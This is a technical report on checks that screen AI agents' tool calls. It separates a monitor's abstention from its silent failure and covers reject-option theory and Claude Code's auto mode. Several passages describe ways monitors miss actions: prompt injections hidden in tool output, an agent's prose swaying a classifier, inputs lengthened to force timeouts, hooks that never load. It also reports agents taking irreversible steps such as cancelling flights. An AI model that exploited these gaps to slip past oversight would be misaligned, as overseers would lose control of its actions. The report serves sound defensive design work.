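# Telling "No Opinion" from "Could Not Evaluate" in the Oversight of AI Agents

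## What a check on an agent's action can report

An AI agent is a language model combined with a program, the harness, that carries out the actions the model requests. The model itself only writes text. The harness sends it a prompt, reads the reply, performs any requested action, returns the result, and repeats until the work ends. The part of a reply that requests an action, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message, is a *tool call*. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) treats the model as untrusted and describes its reply as "a request, not a decision". Other software, or a person, has to make the decision.

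A *check* is any monitor, classifier or policy rule that examines an action the agent proposes to take. The *gate* is the code that reads the results of the checks and lets the action run, stops it or sends it for review. (Some authors use "gate" or "guardrail" for what is called a check here.) In many systems, the gate receives nothing whether a check has no position on an action or has crashed, so a broken check looks like one that found no problem.

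### Why systems stack several checks

Tools seldom block a bad request on their own. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) ran a customer-service agent on simulated airline tasks where the booking software executed any well-formed call, including cancellations that the airline's policy forbade. With a small, older model, 78% of the failures they observed left the database wrong and produced no error message. They then added four fixed rules, each a short program that read the proposed call and the booking record before the call ran and returned either "allow" or "reject". The share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%.

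Fixed rules take little compute, give the same answer every time and can be inspected. But their accuracy depends on how well people write them. In the airline tests, one rule was right in all 161 of its rejections, while another was right in only 5%. A rule can also test only what someone managed to express in terms of the call and the current state of the system, which rarely includes whether a user would mind losing a particular folder.

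A classifier can assess actions that no fixed rule matches. It is usually a second language model that reads part of the conversation and the proposed action, then judges whether the action should go ahead. Each check requires an extra model request, and the classifier can be wrong or unavailable. A person is the fallback. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes this order in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In "auto mode", Claude Code applies fixed rules to the actions they match, allows file reads and most edits inside the project, and sends everything else to the classifier. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, the harness goes back to asking the user.

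People stop reading permission prompts when they are asked about every action, even though asking every time would be simpler. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. Testers stopped only six of the commands that the classifier let through. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had little to lose in a mock environment, so the gap may be smaller among people guarding their own files. Those conditions don't explain the decline within sessions as easily. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Human attention is limited, which is a good reason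 to reserve it for the few actions that automated checks could not settle.

### A deletion and three checks

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to free up disk space in a software project. The agent proposes the command `rm -rf old-results`, which deletes the directory `old-results` and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Three checks look at the command before it runs:

- The *secrets rule* is a fixed rule about passwords and access keys. It covers commands that would print them or send them somewhere.
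- The *deletion rule* is a fixed rule about removing files. It holds one list of directories that the agent may delete and one of directories that it must leave alone, and it refers every other target to a person.
- The *classifier* is a language model that receives the user's request and the proposed command, and judges whether the request covers the command.

A *verdict* is a result that gives a judgment on the action, and there are three of them. The deletion rule returns *allow* if `old-results` is on its list of deletable directories. This approves only the deletion, and the other two checks can still stop the command. The rule returns *deny* if the directory is on the protected list. A denial usually includes a reason, which the harness passes to the model so that the agent can try something else. The checks in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures, can return corrective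 feedback instead of a plain block. If the agent uses up its retries, the check permanently blocks the call and alerts a person.

If the directory is on neither list, the deletion rule returns *ask for review*. This is also a verdict, because the rule finished running and its result was that a person should look. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes software in which a call that needs approval pauses the run. The application can store the paused run and resume it once somebody has answered.

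The secrets rule gives no verdict on `rm -rf old-results` because the command neither prints nor sends anything. The result should be an *abstention*, meaning that the check worked correctly and gives no verdict. An abstention is called *not applicable* when none of the check's rules covers the action. The secrets rule will abstain on most of a coding agent's actions, so its *coverage*, the share of actions on which it gives a verdict, is low by design.

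Not applicable is weaker than allow, because a check that returns it has not assessed the action. Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the manual for the small programs ("hooks") that users can attach to Claude Code as checks, describes a script similar to the deletion rule. The script denies any command that contains `rm -rf`, but for a milder command such as `rm file.txt` it ends without output. The manual notes that "staying silent doesn't approve it", and the command still goes through the ordinary permission steps. If all three checks on the deletion return not applicable, then none has assessed it, whereas three results of allow would mean that all of them had. The airline rules of Reddy and colleagues cannot express this difference because each can return only two results, so a rule about cancellations has to return allow for a baggage change that it never assessed.

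A check can also abstain because it is *too uncertain*. The classifier may read the whole exchange about disk space and still have no good grounds for deciding whether the user wanted those results deleted. A separate body of theory covers how unsure a classifier should be before it abstains. Unlike the secrets rule's abstention, which requires no response from the gate, this kind requires *escalation*, in which the undecided action goes to a person or a stronger check.

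Some designs deny an action when they are uncertain about it. Anthropic's classifier blocks a forced deletion if the target is a variable whose value it cannot trace, and the block clears once the agent writes out the actual path. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a set of formally verified rules for tool calls, denies any call whose effect it cannot determine, including general shell commands, and counts the denial among its fail-closed errors. In this report's terms, that case is an abstention rather than an error, because the program did what its designers intended with a call that its rules do not model. The designers chose to treat the abstention as a denial.

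### When the check itself goes wrong

An *evaluation failure* occurs when a check should have examined the action but did not complete a valid evaluation. The deletion rule might crash while reading its lists. The classifier can fail in more ways, and Anthropic's *Error reference* lists three for Claude Code: the model behind the classifier is overloaded, the harness cannot parse the model's answer, or the conversation is too long for the classifier to read. In the first two cases, the harness holds the action back and the agent can retry. In the third, the user gets an ordinary permission prompt, or the run aborts if no user is present.

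A wrong verdict is different from a failed check. If the classifier works normally but allows a deletion that the user would have hated, the gate has received a valid result, and no procedure for failed checks will catch the mistake. *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds a language-model check into an operating system, makes this distinction explicitly. Its rule for failures applies when the model is unavailable. To guard against well-formed but wrong probabilities, the system relies on a calibration test at start-up and a further layer of rules.

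A check can fail without its own program detecting the failure. The example script in Anthropic's manual extracts the command from its input with a helper program, `jq`, which the manual tells readers to install. On a machine without `jq`, the extraction yields an empty string. The script searches that string for `rm -rf`, finds nothing and ends exactly as it does for a harmless command. The gate then has a *silence*, a result that carries no verdict and does not show whether the check abstained or failed.

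The last possible result is that the check was *never run*. This is also an evaluation failure if the check should have run, but it needs a separate name because it leaves so little evidence. A crash produces an error code and a stalled check misses a deadline, but a check that never started does neither, so nothing reports the problem.

A wrong file path is the mildest mistake, because the harness tries to start a script that does not exist and the attempt visibly fails. Anthropic advises users to watch for the failure notice the first time a policy hook runs. A mistake in the hook's filter, which selects the tools the hook applies to, is harder to notice. For example, a filter meant to select every tool from a server named "memory" selects none of them if its author leaves off the wildcard at the end, so the hook never starts even though its configuration looks correct. Rules can also fail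 to load. Claude Code caps the number of hooks that packaged instructions, called skills, may register in a session. A skill that exceeds the cap runs with none of its hooks, which the user can discover from a line in the debug log.

A similar hazard exists when checks are made after the agent has acted. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of the damage agents do over repeated runs, used small programs called verifiers to check the final state of a database. A misspelled server name in a task's configuration would have silently dropped a verifier, which could have made a failed run count as a pass. A survey of all 76 verifiers found no such error, and the study's code now tests for it.

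A correctly configured check can still cover less than its owner thinks. OpenAI warns that its input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain. If the deletion rule is an input guardrail and the first agent hands the cleanup to a second, the rule never examines the second agent's `rm -rf`.

These failures are hard to notice because most checks normally don't run on a given action. A well-configured harness skips the deletion rule when the agent runs a test suite, and that skip leaves the same trace as a faulty one. To tell them apart, the gate needs to compare the results it receives with its own list of the checks that should report on that action. Without such a list, the gate can't detect the failure in the deletion example, where the deletion rule did not load, the secrets rule abstains and the classifier returns allow. The gate receives one approval and no objections, just as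 it would if the deletion rule had evaluated the command and found it outside its scope.

### The agent's own decision not to act

An agent may also hold back by itself, for example by stopping to ask the user whether anyone still needs `old-results`. Researchers call this abstention too, but it happens before the agent has proposed a deletion, so the checks have nothing to examine. A check abstains only after the agent has decided to go ahead.

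Designers can easily confuse an agent's own restraint with a check on its actions when they hope that the first will make up for the second. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents hold back when they should, using 263 automatically generated pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version was in order and the other contained a single flaw, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence, that should have made the agent refuse or ask. An agent scored only if it handled both versions correctly, so always acting or always refusing would score zero. The best of 17 models got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 got fewer than half. Some agents carried out the irreversible step first and declined afterwards, for instance by cancelling a flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Models released since then may do better. Still, an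 agent's restraint is a poor substitute for a missing check, because the agent has no particular reason to be more careful when the deletion rule fails to load.

### Fail open, fail closed

When a check fails, a system that *fails open* lets the action go ahead, and one that *fails closed* stops it. Computer security has long treated failing open as a defect. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it as falling back, after an error, to a state less secure than other available options. The entry attributes this to a wish to "fail functional" and reduce administration and support costs, and says that failing open at the least gives administrators a false sense of security.

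Agent systems differ in whether they fail open or closed. Reddy and colleagues chose to fail open because they did not want bugs in their rules to block legitimate work. If a rule raises an error, the harness records the error and runs the call. Claude Code's hooks also mostly fail open unless the user sets them to block. Failing closed has drawbacks too. While the checking model in *Governed MCP* is down, the system denies every tool call by every agent. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot system that stops all actions by default if the checking layer crashes, and acknowledges that stopping may itself cause a failure in a time-critical operation.

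Both terms describe a response to failure, so a gate can apply them only if it can detect a failure. If the gate stops the action whenever a check returns no verdict, the secrets rule will halt nearly everything the agent does. Letting the action proceed in all those cases would mean that a deletion rule gives no protection when it crashes.

| What reaches the gate | What the gate should do | In the example |
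|---|---|---|
| An abstention, reported as one | If not applicable, leave this check out and rely on the others. If too uncertain, escalate. If no check gives a verdict, use a default set in advance. | The secrets rule does not cover the deletion, so the deletion rule and the classifier settle it. |
| A failure, reported as one | Record it, then follow the policy set for this check: retry, escalate, fail closed or fail open. | The deletion rule has crashed, so the gate holds the command until the rule works or a person decides. |
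| Silence | The gate can only treat both cases alike. | Going ahead risks an unexamined deletion. Stopping also blocks every command that the silent check was never meant to cover. |

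## How a classifier decides to abstain

A classifier that must label every command "harmful" or "harmless" will do so even when it has almost no grounds for either label. A *reject option* lets it decline to choose. C. K. Chow worked out the theory in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, where poor printing and device noise made some characters hard to identify. Chow's design had one channel for each character and another for rejections. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) then described the best possible rule for rejecting and related the error rate to the reject rate. A rejection in this sense is an abstention by a check that is too uncertain to choose a label, and the rule sets how uncertain it has to be.

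### Chow's rule

Suppose a classifier gives each class a probability, and call the highest of these *p*. A right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and a rejection costs *d*, which covers the time of whoever has to look at the input instead. If the classifier answers with the likeliest class, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so answering has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Rejecting costs *d* whatever the true class turns out to be. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when *d* < 1 − *p*, which rearranges to

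*p* < 1 − *d*.

At *d* = 0.1, the classifier answers only if it is at least 90% sure. A two-class classifier never rejects when *d* is 0.5 or more, because the likelier class always has a probability of at least 0.5. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), gives 0.5 as an upper limit on *d* because above it even a random guess has a lower expected penalty than a rejection.

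Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the reject rate alone. If *d* is lowered from 0.10 to 0.09, the classifier starts to reject inputs on which its chance of error is between 9% and 10%. If 2% of all inputs fall in that band, answering them had added about 0.19 percentage points to the error rate. Adding up the contributions from all such bands between zero and *d* gives the whole error rate without labeling any inputs, but the result is only as accurate as the classifier's probabilities.

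When a check evaluates an agent's actions, some errors are worse than others. For the earlier command `rm -rf old-results`, we might assign a loss of 100 to a missed harmful action, 10 to a wrong block and 2 to a review. If *h* is the probability that the command is harmful, allowing it has an expected loss of 100*h* and blocking it has an expected loss of 10(1 − *h*).

| Probability of harm | Allow | Block | Review | Cheapest |
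|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 9.9 | 2 | Allow |
| 5% | 5 | 9.5 | 2 | Review |
| 50% | 50 | 5 | 2 | Review |
| 90% | 90 | 1 | 2 | Block |

Allowing is better than review when 100*h* < 2, so when *h* is below 2%. Blocking is better than review when 10(1 − *h*) < 2, so when *h* is above 80%. Between those two values, the check abstains and the gate escalates. If nobody were available to review, the check would switch from allowing to blocking at about 9.1%, where both have an expected loss of about 9.1. If the loss from each review were 5 instead of 2, the range for review would shrink to between 5% and 50%. At about 9.1 the range would disappear, because review would no longer be better than both allowing and blocking at any value of *h*.

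This calculation assumes that the classifier's probabilities are correct. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that Chow's rule is inappropriate when the scores are estimates, as they are in practice, and recommend deriving the threshold from measured error rates. The 2% limit is especially sensitive to estimation errors. If a classifier assigns a 1% probability of harm to a group of commands of which 4% are harmful, each approval has an average cost of 4, twice the cost of a review. Detecting this error takes a lot of labelled data, because a thousand such commands would include about 40 harmful ones instead of the expected 10.

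### Ambiguity and novelty

A classifier can be at risk of error for two different reasons. *Ambiguity rejection* covers inputs that could belong to more than one class. For example, some users who ask an agent to free up disk space want their old results deleted and others don't, but both groups may write the same request. More training data won't help, because the input doesn't contain whatever separates the two groups. Hendrickx and colleagues also count as ambiguous the regions where a model is too simple for the pattern it has to learn, and more data doesn't fix those errors either.

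*Novelty rejection* means abstaining on inputs unlike anything in the training data. In *Abstaining Machine Learning*, Schuster (2024) gives the example of a classifier that knows four breeds of dog and receives a photograph of a cat, so none of its answers can be right. A photograph of a dog in the snow may also be a problem if every training picture was taken in summer, although in that case a right answer exists. A check trained on shell commands faces a similar problem when the agent starts using a database tool.

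A threshold on the highest probability often misses novelty. Many classifiers learn only where the boundary between classes runs, not which inputs are common. If the cat lies far on the husky side of the boundary, the classifier may label it a husky with 99% confidence. Detecting novelty requires a model of the training inputs themselves, for example one that measures how far a new input lies from its nearest neighbours in the training set. Such a model needs no labels, but it can't detect ambiguity, so a check that should abstain on both novel and ambiguous inputs generally needs two mechanisms, or one model that captures both kinds of information.

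### Where to put the rejector

Hendrickx and colleagues use *rejector* for the part that decides whether to abstain and *predictor* for the part that answers, and they describe three ways of connecting them.

A *separate rejector* filters inputs before they reach the predictor. It uses only the input, so it is suited to detecting novel inputs, and the predictor doesn't have to run on the ones it rejects. But it can't learn from the predictor's mistakes. A *dependent rejector* runs after the predictor and compares its confidence with a threshold. Engineers can add one to an existing classifier, but it is only as good as the confidence measure. An *integrated rejector* is a single model that learns both to answer and to abstain, with abstention as one more output. Joint training can improve both abilities, but changing how often the model abstains may require retraining.

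Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, built an integrated rejector for agent actions and kept one threshold adjustable. Their guard is a small language model that reads the user's task, the agent's earlier steps and the proposed action, and then produces one of three markers: execute, ask or refuse. If refuse is the most probable marker, the action is refused. Otherwise the guard computes

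*q* = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

and lets the action run if *q* reaches the threshold. With probabilities of 0.6 for execute, 0.3 for ask and 0.1 for refuse, *q* is 0.67, so the guard executes at a threshold of 0.5 and asks at 0.8. No setting of the threshold can overturn a refusal.

The researchers trained and tested the guard on 9,203 agent steps, drawn from office software running on their own servers and from public benchmarks. Two language models labelled each step, and the researchers settled disagreements and audited the test set. Untrained open models of three to four billion parameters executed more than 56% of the steps where they should have asked a question. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, executed over 57% of those steps, although it asked needlessly in only 3.7% of the cases where it should have executed. The strongest general models, since superseded, reached 70%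 to 73% accuracy, and the trained guard beat them. Part of its lead may come from having learned the labelling rules that also produced the test answers, although its performance held up on an email service left out of training.

The "ask" marker can record either a verdict or an abstention. Some steps in the training data are labelled "ask" because the target or the user's intent was unclear, so the guard may assign "ask" a high probability, and that result is a verdict. A high threshold also turns low-probability approvals into "ask", and those results are abstentions. Both go to a person, so the action is equally safe either way, but measuring the guard's coverage later requires the probabilities as well as the marker.

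### Coverage and risk

Few teams can put a number on the harm of a wrongly deleted folder. *Selective prediction* avoids this problem by starting from a target for coverage or risk. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) define coverage as the share of inputs that the classifier answers, and *selective risk* as the average loss on those inputs, which is the error rate when every error counts as 1. A designer can fix a minimum coverage and minimise the risk, or fix a maximum risk and maximise the coverage. To cover 90% of inputs, the designer runs the classifier on held-out examples and sets the threshold at the 10th percentile of its confidence scores.

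Coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and accuracy on those answers don't mean much separately. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all questions, the first model answers 0.05% wrongly and 4.95% correctly, while the second answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. These figures don't show which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. A fair comparison measures both models' accuracy at the same coverage.

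Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of making language models abstain. One trains the model to say that it doesn't know. The other leaves the model unchanged and withholds an answer if a separate confidence score is too low. When both answer the same share of questions, one can have a lower error rate because it gives better answers or because it withholds more of the wrong ones, and the researchers separated these two effects. TruthRL trains a model by rewarding it more for abstaining than for answering wrongly, and 84% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. The figure was 59% for a threshold on the model's raw word probabilities, but 85% for a threshold on a better confidence score, based on how far several sampled answers agree in meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

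So they trained models for accuracy alone and added a threshold afterwards. Across three models of seven to eight billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, the error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. It was 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other training methods. The threshold could also be adjusted after training, whereas retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining moved its coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings. They left agent tasks for future work, but an operator who wants a check to escalate more often during a risky migration would want to make that change without retraining.

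A model can also score well on abstention by abstaining on every difficult question. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that don't exist. The models that abstained most on these also tended to abstain more on real concepts, which suggests that they scored well partly because they abstain more in general. AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets, guards against this, as *TIAR* (2026) describes, by measuring both what share of the unanswerable questions a model abstains on and what share of its abstentions were warranted.

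When a classifier is uncertain because it lacks information, it is sometimes better to look for that information than to abstain. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) tested language models that assess other models' answers, first from memory and then with retrieved documents. Retrieval helped in every combination tested, and it raised one eight-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on one set of factual questions from 44% to 88%. A check on `old-results` might also look at when the files were last used before sending the question to a person.

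### Deferring to someone who also makes mistakes

Chow's *d* is a fixed cost for a rejection, and the cost of 2 for a review assumes that the reviewer is always right. *Learning to defer* drops that assumption by estimating how likely the expert and the classifier each are to be wrong on a given input. The system hands the input over only if doing so lowers the expected cost. If every error has a cost of 1, it defers when the expert's chance of error plus the cost of the expert's time is less than 1 − *p*. The cost of rejecting then varies from input to input, which Hendrickx and colleagues consider more realistic than the constant cost assumed in most of the literature.

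The difference is large for permission prompts. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a reviewer performs like them and never refuses a harmless command, the expected loss from a review is 2 for the reviewer's time plus 100 for each harmful action that gets through, or 2 + 86.4*h*. At a 5% probability of harm, this is 6.3, compared with 5 for allowing the command. At 50%, it is 45.2, compared with 5 for blocking it. With these values, such a review never has the lowest expected loss, whatever the probability of harm. Review becomes the best choice for some commands once the reviewer catches more than 22% of the harmful ones, but it is the best choice across the full range from 2% to 80% only if the reviewer catches them all.

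### A timeout has no score

Hendrickx and colleagues represent a classifier with a reject option as a function that returns either a class or the symbol ∅, for rejection. Because ∅ is in the output space, a rejection means the function ran and returned a result. A timeout is not in the output space, since the function returned nothing.

Each method above also needs a number as input. Chow's rule compares a probability with a threshold, selective prediction ranks inputs by confidence, and Chen and colleagues' guard divides one probability by another. If the request to the model times out, none of these numbers exists, and even a reply may not provide one. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) reports language-model judges that returned correctly formatted records with empty fields.

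A programmer can fill the gap with a default value, such as a harm probability of 0.5. In the cost example, that sends the command for review, which may be sensible. But the 0.5 in the log will look like an uncertain result from the classifier, when the classifier never received the command.

Abstentions and failures also respond differently to the confidence threshold. If an operator lowers it far enough, the classifier stops abstaining for uncertainty, but timeouts remain because they don't depend on the threshold.

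*Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) draws the same distinction for medical tests. It separates *valid* inconclusive results, where the test worked and its value lies between clearly positive and clearly negative, from *invalid* ones, such as those from a contaminated sample. Repeating a test that gave a valid inconclusive result should give another, barring measurement error or a change in the patient. A contaminated sample is often worth replacing because the second test may give a clear answer. For a gate, likewise, a retry may well fix a timeout, but asking an uncertain classifier the same question again mostly wastes a request.

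### How miscounted failures distort the figures

Suppose a check is meant to examine 1,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful. It times out on 100, abstains on 100, and gives verdicts on the other 800, and 40 of those verdicts are wrong. There are four ways to count the timeouts in the statistics.

| Timeouts counted as | Coverage | Abstention rate | Error rate among verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A category of their own | 80% | 10%, plus 10% failures | 5% |
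| Abstentions | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| Nothing (dropped) | 88.9% | 11.1% | 5% |
| Approvals, 20 of them wrong | 90% | 10% | 6.7% |

Dropping the timeouts raises coverage by almost nine points without adding any verdicts. Counting them as abstentions keeps coverage correct but doubles the apparent abstention rate, which can lead an operator to the wrong fix. An operator who wants 90% coverage sees 80% and loosens the threshold. To reach 90%, the classifier has to answer all 100 actions on which it had sensibly abstained. If it gets 30 of those wrong, the error rate rises from 5% to 7.8%, and the 100 timeouts still occur.

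The percentile method can fail in a way that is even harder to notice. Suppose 10% of the held-out examples are timeouts that somebody recorded with a confidence of zero. They fill the bottom tenth of the ranking, so a threshold set for 90% coverage excludes only them. The classifier then answers every input it can process, however low its confidence.

The 5% error rate in the table covers only the actions that received a verdict. Suppose 20 of the 50 harmful actions timed out, and the check wrongly allowed 3 of the other 30. The check then missed 10% of the harmful actions it finished examining, but if the gate fails open, 23 of the 50 (46%) went ahead. Harmful actions could plausibly cluster among the timeouts, because long sessions take longer to examine and give an agent more opportunity to go wrong, and an attacker may be able to make an input long on purpose.

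Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023) stress in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* that an analyst can't tell from the data alone why results are missing, and so has to find out what caused the gaps. Shinkins and colleagues cite heart scans whose readability depended on the weight of the valve, which rises with calcium deposits, so an unreadable scan was itself evidence. In a study of scans for bladder cancer, by contrast, five of 747 had failed for technical reasons unrelated to the disease. The researchers left these out and reported how many there were and why they had failed, which is a reasonable way to exclude failed scans.

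In the same study, valid but inconclusive scans made up 15% of the results. When they were excluded, 99% of the patients with a positive scan had cancer. The figure fell to 58% when they were counted as positive, on the grounds that those patients would need a further examination anyway. Despite such differences, only 35% of 1,156 diagnostic studies adequately reported inconclusive or missing results.

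The effect varies among language-model judges. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected 52,500 judgments, of which 94.2% contained a readable verdict. It calculated error rates with the unreadable judgments counted as positive, counted as negative, and left out. The error rate changed by less than two percentage points for five of seven models, and the largest change was 6.1 points. Most of the unreadable judgments came from the smallest model, which failed to give a readable verdict in 23% of its ratings. A reliable judge may therefore need little correction, but confirming this requires counting its failures.

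A range is more honest than a single figure when there are many failures. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measured how often a judge changed its verdict when the wording of the safety policy changed. One judge, Gemini Flash, gave malformed output on 55 of 300 items. The study reports one rate that leaves these items out and another that counts each of them as a change. Even with no changes at all among the 245 readable items, the range would run from 0% to 18.3%. (The lower figure is not a strict minimum. If 49 of the 245 had changed, leaving out the failures would give 20%, but the true rate could be as low as 16.3% if none of the 55 unreadable items hid a change.)

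Counting a failure as an answer can reward the failure. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests whether judges give the same verdict when the question is rephrased. If a refusal counted as a verdict, a judge that refused every question would receive the highest score for consistency. The benchmark therefore reports refusals separately and keeps the raw text of malformed replies instead of assigning them to the nearest label.

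### Cases on the boundary

A missing verdict is an abstention if the check evaluated the right action using the evidence it was designed to use, and a failure otherwise. Three situations make this hard to establish.

If a novelty detector rejects a command because it is unlike the training data, the check has abstained as intended. Without a detector, the classifier usually gives a verdict anyway. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a classifier built to recognise harmful content. It flagged 85% of the violations in a curated set, but only 54% of the prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads) in a benchmark for agents. Llama Guard can only answer "safe" or "unsafe", so it approved the other 46%, and these count as wrong verdicts rather than failures.

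Novelty can also be a symptom of a fault elsewhere. Hendrickx and colleagues list broken sensors among its causes. Suppose the program that passes commands to the classifier breaks and sends an empty string instead of a deletion command. A good novelty detector correctly rejects the empty string, but nothing has examined the deletion, so this is an evaluation failure even though every part of the classifier worked. Sending that one command to a person is safe enough, but somebody also has to repair the program, and a log full of abstentions doesn't show that it is broken.

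**Evidence cut off by a length limit.** Early in a long session, the user wrote that `old-results` must stay until Friday. The harness trims the conversation to fit the classifier's length limit, which removes this message. From what is left, the classifier estimates a 1% probability of harm, below the 2% threshold for allowing the command. The classifier ran without crashing, and its score is sound for the shortened conversation.

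A wrong score based on a truncated conversation is an evaluation failure if the check's specification requires it to examine the whole conversation, even though the score looks valid. If the designers chose to have the check read only the last ten messages, the score is a valid but wrong verdict from a check with a narrow view. The classifier often can't distinguish these cases, because its input may contain no sign that anything is missing. The harness removed the text, so it should record the cut and pass that record on with the score. Claude Code avoids the problem by prompting for permission when a conversation is too long.

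A model that answers "I cannot assess this" may have read the request and the command and found too little evidence to decide, which is an abstention. It may have noticed that the command is missing from its input, which is a failure. Or it may have declined because the material looked dangerous. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, call this last behaviour *safety refusal* and distinguish it from *epistemic abstention*, in which a model lacks the basis for a reliable answer. A check exists to examine dangerous material, so the gate should treat a safety refusal as a failure, even though the model was running and gave a coherent reply.

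The wording of a reply is weak evidence of which case applies. Some replies both abstain and answer, for instance by rejecting a question's premise and then giving a figure. Lim and colleagues therefore had a second model record separately whether each reply abstained and whether it attempted an answer. They included invalid replies in the total but did not count them as abstentions. Such models make mistakes too. *TIAR* reports that the model AbstentionBench uses to recognise abstentions and mark answers was 82.3% accurate when its developers compared it with human annotators.

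Rephrasing the question can also help show why a model abstained. *JudgeSense* counts pairs of equivalent prompts where a judge refuses one and answers the other. If a check declines to assess `rm -rf old-results` under one wording of its instructions but gives a clear verdict under another, the problem is probably the instructions. A designer can avoid much of this guesswork by giving the model an explicit "insufficient evidence" output, with a field for what is missing, and by having the gate treat any other reply without a verdict as a failure.

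## When a language-model check returns no verdict

A fixed rule usually runs on the same machine as the harness and either finishes or crashes. For a language-model check, the harness has to assemble the input, send it to a server and wait, the model has to write an answer, and a parser has to turn that answer into a verdict. Each step can fail on its own, and a retry fixes some of these failures but not others. Claude Code's auto mode is a good case study because Anthropic documents what the harness does after each kind of failure.

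### One request from start to finish

Before the classifier reviews `rm -rf old-results`, the harness selects what the classifier will read. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the harness includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's own prose, which might persuade the classifier to approve the command, and tool output, where an attacker may have planted instructions. The classifier therefore doesn't see what the agent found in `old-results`. To fill part of this gap, the harness runs `git status` before a command like this one and adds to the classifier's input whether the project contains uncommitted work.

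Mistakes at this step can lead to a normal-looking verdict on the wrong material. If a hook changes `old-results` to `results` after the classifier has approved the command, no check has examined the command that will actually run. Claude Code can detect such a change and deny the call, and the agent can then submit the new version for review.

Next, the input has to fit into the classifier's context window, the most text the model can read at once. Resending a conversation that is too long can't help, so Claude Code tries to *compact* it by replacing earlier messages with a summary. Like trimming, compacting can remove an early instruction, such as the user's request to keep `old-results` until Friday. Anthropic warns of this risk and recommends a fixed deny rule for any restriction that must always apply.

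The request then has to reach a working model. Claude Code's error message can identify the problem as a rate limit, an overloaded server, a server error, a timeout or a failed connection. Many of these problems clear up quickly, but some only look temporary. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts models, an account without access to the classifier's model gets the message "temporarily unavailable" on every attempt until somebody grants access. An expired login used to make every classifier request fail, so auto mode denied every action it was supposed to check until the harness had a valid login again. Now the harness renews the login and retries once. Requests can also fail because the API credit has run out, which cut short two of the test runs in *JudgeSense*.

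The model may also decline to answer, for example by writing "I can't help with that", which the parser can't read as a verdict. Or a safety filter separate from the model may stop the request. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) point out in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* that the API they used reports such a refusal with status code 200, the code for success. The only sign is the word "refusal" in the field that gives the reason the reply ended. A program that checks only for error codes will carry on as if it had received an answer.

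Even when the model answers, the answer may be unusable. Harnesses limit the length of a reply, and a model that begins with an explanation may reach the limit before it gives a verdict. The program may then record the unfinished sentence as the answer. Partly for this reason, *JudgeSense* allowed every judge 1,024 tokens (word fragments). Reviewing items in batches can also leave some items without a verdict. In one of the benchmark's tests, a batch of fifty came back with eight items missing. The researchers rejected the batch because every label after a gap would have gone to the wrong item.

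Finally, the answer may arrive incomplete or not at all. In newer versions of Claude Code, the server that runs the agent's model can review the actions the model proposes and return the results in the same response. If the response breaks off before the results arrive, Claude Code denies the actions. If the response is complete but contains no results, Claude Code treats the server as not reviewing the session and sends its own requests to the classifier. These requests get the actions reviewed even if the server did send results and a proxy removed them.

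### What Claude Code does without a verdict

Auto mode never approves an action without a verdict. But the user and the agent still need to know whether the classifier judged the deletion unsafe or returned no verdict, and Claude Code treats these cases differently. The table compares a real denial with two kinds of failure.

| | Classifier judged the action unsafe | Classifier's answer was unreadable | Safety filter refused the classifier's request |
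|---|---|---|---|
| User gets a notification | Yes | No | No |
| Action appears in the list of recent blocks | Yes | No | No |
| Denial counts toward the return to human prompts | Yes | No exemption documented | No |
| What the message tells the agent | The reason for the block | Try again later | Continue with other tasks |
| A hook can invite the agent to retry | Yes | No | No |

The notification and the list let the user approve a blocked action or change the rules that led to the block. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* advises users to read the text under a denied call to find out whether anything needs fixing. If the classifier failed, a new rule wouldn't have helped. Omitting these failures keeps the list short and useful, but it also hides them from a user who relies on the list to judge whether the classifier is working.

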